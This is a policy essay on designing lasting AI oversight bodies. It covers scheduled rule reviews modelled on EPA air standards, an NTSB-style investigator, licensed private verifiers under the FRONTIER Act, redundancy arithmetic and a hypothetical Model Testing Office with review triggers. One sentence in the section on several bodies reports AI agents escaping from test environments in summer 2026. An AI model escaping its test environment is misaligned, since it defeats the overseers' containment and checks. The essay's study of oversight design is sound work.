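Under planned adaptation, an oversight body continues with the same purpose but commits in advance to revising its rules. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) sets two conditions for this. Someone must have committed to reconsidering the policy from scratch, and someone must be gathering new evidence for that review.

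They screened 32 US initiatives for reviewing existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and found five that met both conditions. In six of the failures, regulators had promised to review rules every two, three or five years, but they couldn't confirm that anyone had done so. Others involved what they called learning without changing. For instance, the federal highway safety agency had published studies on what its past rules had achieved, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule. AISI risks ending up in the same category, because it learns quickly but has no rules of its own to change.

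The most developed of the five deals with air pollution. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. EPA researchers summarize what scientists know about a pollutant, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary before policy officials consider changing the standard.

These reviews changed what the EPA measured for airborne particles as well as how much it allowed. The early standard covered all suspended particles, because people worried about visible black smoke. When studies linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, the EPA switched to those under 10 micrometers across, and later set limits for those under 2.5. Congress also funded a ten-year research program aimed at the coming reviews. An AI regulator that uses a training compute threshold may also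 need to switch to a different measure, which it couldn't do if it only had the power to adjust the number.

The stakes were high. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean air rules produced about three quarters of the benefits of all US regulation and that particles accounted for 90 percent of that, which would be about two thirds of the total. (The uncertainty in these estimates is very large.)

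The schedule worked less well. The EPA often missed its five-year deadlines, and several reviews began only after somebody sued and a court ordered them. The agency changed the particle standard three times in about three decades. That might have been fast enough for lung disease, but it would be far too slow for updating a list of cyber tests. The case does support putting deadlines in a statute, because a court can enforce them, while an agency can quietly drop a deadline it set for itself.

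Surprisingly few agencies practice planned adaptation, given how sensible it sounds. McCray and colleagues found none that had promoted it enthusiastically, and where it exists, outsiders imposed it. Officials told them that budgets for writing new rules were already stretched. It is also awkward to punish a company for breaking a rule that the agency may soon relax, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak. It is more puzzling that the companies and campaigners who lose a fight over a new rule seldom press for a scheduled review. McCray and colleagues suspect that companies prefer a poor but stable rule to one that keeps disrupting their plans, and that campaigners expect companies to outspend them at every review.

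A schedule of regular reviews can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. American scientists revised the recommended daily amounts of nutrients about every five years until their core government funding stopped in 1995. After that, they could revise an amount only when enough sponsors had agreed to pay for the work, and a 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine sponsors.

The International Risk Governance Council's *Risk regulation* recommends exploring the idea for fast-moving technologies with uncertain risks. Xavier would add "if-then" triggers to scheduled reviews, so that stricter controls start automatically when a certain capability or pattern of incidents appears. An annual review catches an unexpected development about six months late on average. A trigger can catch one immediately, but only if somebody anticipated it, so an oversight body probably needs both.

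A badly drafted review requirement can prevent officials from acting on what they find. The FRONTIER Act would have officials review its compute threshold, $10^{26}$ operations, at least every two years. They would have to consider that training is becoming more efficient, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill would allow them only to raise it.

### Using several bodies

All five of McCray and colleagues' examples separate the people who study the evidence from the people who decide on the rule. In US aviation, for example, the FAA certifies aircraft and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Both were in the same government department in 1974, when cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners. Critics charged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted the board's advice on fixing the doors, and Congress made the board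 independent in 1975. FAA staff still help with some investigations, but they can't take part in deciding the probable cause.

The board can't order anyone to do anything. By the time McCray and colleagues wrote, it had made well over 10,000 recommendations, and the relevant authorities had carried out more than 80 percent of them. A board can raise that figure by avoiding recommendations it expects people to reject, so the figure doesn't prove influence, but it is a good record for a body without powers. Its investigators are on call before anything goes wrong, and they study near misses as well as crashes. A similar body for AI could have investigated the agents that escaped from test environments in summer 2026. AISI could hardly have investigated them neutrally, because one of the incidents was its own.

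Another version of overlap puts private companies between the government and the developers. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two shortages. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules, and industry standards lack democratic approval for the value judgments in them. Hadfield and Clark would have the government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Competition would then reward whoever found the cheapest way of meeting the public goal. (Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the customers.)

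The FRONTIER Act would apply a version of this to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it concluded that an earlier finding no longer held. The government would have to revoke a verifier's license if technology had made its methods obsolete. Laws rarely treat falling behind as a reason to close an overseer. OpenAI has endorsed the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026), but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee two months after its introduction.

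AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would choose and pay the organizations that judge them, so a verifier known for strictness would lose customers. In principle, the government prevents this by withdrawing licenses from lenient verifiers. But to do that, it has to tell good methods from bad ones, which requires the technical knowledge it is assumed to lack.

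A government can judge verifiers by outcomes when the harm is fraudulent payments, which happen every day, but not when it is a catastrophe. This is a problem for Hadfield and Clark if they answer that a government only needs to measure outcomes. Suppose one verifier's only client has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year and another's has a 5 percent chance. The chance that neither client causes a disaster in five years is nearly three in four, and the government then couldn't tell from their records which was more dangerous. Officials would have to judge the verifiers by their methods instead, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

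Several proposals could weaken the conflict of interest. AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. The FRONTIER Act relies on conflict-of-interest rules, but it would also shield licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason for them to be careful. Connecticut may provide the first real evidence, because a 2026 law lets the state approve up to five verifiers in a pilot program. Even supporters such as Hadfield and Freedman accept, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, that some tasks require a government.

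A third model, supervised self-regulation, comes from finance. US brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for them under a federal agency's supervision. Mark, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that AI developers form a similar organization. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. Industry funding would let the organization pay market wages, and developers would lend it safety staff to help write the audit rules.

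This would deal with the problem Anthropic raised when it dropped its pause, because the same rules would bind its rivals. The companies could capture the organization, though. Mark replies that every form of regulation faces that danger and that companies already lobby in private. That is true, but a handful of developers with seats on the board would be unusually well placed to agree on rules that suited all of them.

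### How much safety a second body adds

Suppose an oversight body has a 10 percent chance of closing each year. Its chance of lasting five years is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

With two such bodies whose fates are independent, the chance that at least one lasts five years is

$$1-(1-0.59)^2 \approx 0.83$$

A third body raises it to 93 percent. The advantage of having several bodies holds up fairly well even if they must share one budget and are weaker as a result. Two bodies still do better than one as long as each has less than about an 18 percent chance of closing per year.

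Independence is the doubtful assumption. Suppose that each year there is a chance $s$ of a political shock, such as an election won by opponents of AI regulation, that closes every body at once. Each body also has a chance $i$ of closing for reasons of its own, and the two dangers together still come to 10 percent a year. The chance that at least one of two bodies lasts five years is then

$$(1-s)^5\left[1-\left(1-(1-i)^5\right)^2\right]$$

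| Yearly chance of a shared shock | At least one of two bodies lasts five years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 2% | 80% |
| 5% | 73% |
| 8% | 65% |
| 10% | 59% |

If the shared shock accounts for the whole risk, the second body adds nothing. With a 5 percent shared risk, even a hundred bodies couldn't raise the figure above 77 percent. Placing a second body under a different government, legislature or funding source therefore helps much more than adding a third beside the first. Two offices in one ministry are close to the bottom row, while an American center and a British institute are nearer the top. Even so, in September 2026 a single White House request cut off AISI's access to new models as well.

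The FRONTIER Act would add private verifiers but bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reports. State attorneys general could receive the verifiers' reports and sue to enforce parts of the law, which would preserve some overlap. But if a later Congress repealed the law, or a Secretary of Commerce stopped licensing verifiers, there might be no state system to fall back on.

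Besides helping oversight survive, a second body may notice what the first one misses. If each overlooks a dangerous ability 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both overlook it only 4 percent of the time. Institutes that use the same testing software will make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Overlap also takes up developers' time and lets them play one overseer against another. Asterisk favors spreading authority widely but acknowledges that this can slow down a future government with good policies.

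### Letting the body go and keeping its work

If oversight bodies are likely to be reorganized anyway, designers can concentrate on what the next body will need, which is mostly test data, software, experienced staff and access to models. The best evidence for this approach is Lewis's finding that the functions of closed federal agencies nearly always pass to another body. The Office of Technology Assessment is a warning that this transfer can fail, since no dedicated team did its work for 24 years after it closed.

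Software is the easiest part to protect, because a government can publish it, as AISI did with Inspect. Test problems are harder to protect, because developers could train their models on published ones. A government could instead deposit the problems with a second public body that has no role in testing. The FRONTIER Act would require developers and verifiers to keep unredacted assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years, so a new verifier could start from its predecessor's work.

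Access agreements are the weak point for AI institutes, as the American center's renegotiations in 2025 showed. An agreement could cover whichever body the government puts in charge of testing, instead of naming a particular institute. A company might refuse to sign that, since it would be trusting an institution that didn't exist yet. A statute could require the same access without the company's consent.

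If a successor body needed a year to hire staff and rebuild tests, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about fivefold in that time on AISI's trend. A wind-down period like the one in Texas would let the old body keep testing while the new one got ready.

Asterisk borrows the term "graceful degradation" from engineering, where it describes systems that keep working when parts of them fail. Its best example is a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, but could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The protection would still work if the department didn't want to enforce it, and nobody would have to reform or replace the department first.

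This approach preserves bad habits as well as good ones, as it did when the offshore drilling regulator was broken up. It can also overload the receiving body. When Texas abolished its Lottery Commission in 2025, it moved the work to the Department of Licensing and Regulation. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, a review a few years earlier had found that department already stretched by decades of taking in new or troubled programs.

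### What AI tools can speed up

Overseers can use AI too. Hadfield and Clark imagine a private regulator that builds machine-learning tools to monitor banks continuously instead of inspecting them once a year. Banks would have to let it sample their transactions and check their AI systems automatically. They doubt that the public sector would build such tools, but this seems too pessimistic, since AISI built Inspect, a tool for evaluating AI models. The evidence is less encouraging for harder work such as designing evaluations, where METR's staff judged none of the AI models' designs useful.

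Even excellent tools would speed up only part of the process. Suppose an overseer takes 40 weeks to respond to a new danger, with 8 weeks for testing, 4 for drafting a rule, 12 for consultation and 16 for legal approval. If AI makes the testing and drafting ten times faster, the total falls to about 29 weeks, and even if they took no time at all, consultation and legal approval would still take 28.

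Developers also have these tools, so an overseer can work faster than before and still fall further behind. In the example, if task length doubles every five months, it grows about 3.6-fold during the original 40 weeks. If AI also speeds up AI research so that the doubling time falls to three months, task length grows about 4.7-fold in the shorter 29 weeks.

The remaining delays mostly come from people's right to refuse, object or decide. An AI model can draft a request for access in seconds, but the company can still decline it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing on an emergency order, and the government would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. AI could perhaps shorten those periods a little by helping both sides read and write faster. But the developer needs time to run its own tests, and the official who decides must understand the case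 well enough to defend the decision. New legal authority takes even longer to obtain. The Texas legislature, for example, holds a regular session only every two years.

Governments can do more about these delays by changing when they happen than by shortening them. An emergency order can take effect at once and give the company a hearing afterward, so the company can still object but the danger doesn't continue while everyone waits. A statute can also grant a power years before anyone needs it. Officials will sometimes use emergency orders to stop a harmless model, so these orders should expire quickly.

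An overseer that relies on AI also needs someone to check its work, because its model might share blind spots with the models it is testing, especially if the same company built both. Texas has already added a suitable question to its sunset reviews, on whether an agency uses AI, how it supervises that use and whether the AI helps it achieve its goals.

### An imagined testing office

Suppose a government wants to set up a Model Testing Office with about 150 staff. The five designs suit different parts of the office, and none would be enough alone.

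The statute should cover what the office can't do without and what opponents would attack first. It should state that the office's purpose is to find out whether advanced models could cause serious harm and to tell the people who can act. It should also provide funding for several years at a time, set a fixed term for the director of perhaps five years, and require the office to send its results to the legislature as well as to ministers. Companies should have to give the office whatever access it needs to assess a model. If the statute only gave the office the right to send a model questions and read the answers, the office would need a new law before it could examine the model's internal activity.

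The statute should also name the body that takes over the office's data, staff and access rights if a later government closes the office. A legislature can repeal all of this, but it would have to do so openly.

The director should control the tests, the software, hiring, the internal structure and the criteria for choosing which models to test, including by making those criteria stricter. Sunset clauses suit individual tests. Each test could expire after a year unless the director renewed it, except for a few kept to compare models over time. A missed renewal would then end one test rather than close the office.

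A review should start on a fixed date each year, or earlier if something has gone wrong:

| Trigger | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Two developers' models solve nearly all of the hardest tests | The tests no longer distinguish between models |
| Someone finds a dangerous ability that the office missed | The methods may be wrong |
| A company releases a model before the office finishes testing it | The office lacks access or staff |
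| Nobody acts on a serious finding within 30 days | The problem is authority, not knowledge |
| Staff or funding falls by a fifth in a year | Someone may be weakening the office quietly |

The director shouldn't decide whether a trigger has occurred, because the director has an obvious reason to say no. An outside panel of scientists, like the one that checks the EPA's evidence, could decide instead and report within 30 days. The director could then have another 30 days to respond in public. On AISI's trend, task length would grow by about a third in those two months, which is tolerable. These triggers cover only failures that people have already imagined, so the annual review should also look for anything else the office has stopped noticing.

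The hardest choice is whether the office should be able to block a release. With that power, it wouldn't have to persuade anyone, but it would face the court challenges that slow regulators down. It would probably be better to give the power to a separate regulator, which would have to respond to any serious finding within, say, two weeks and publish its reasons if it does nothing. The office could then keep changing its tests freely. But the regulator would need some of the same scarce engineers to understand the findings well enough to act on them in two weeks.
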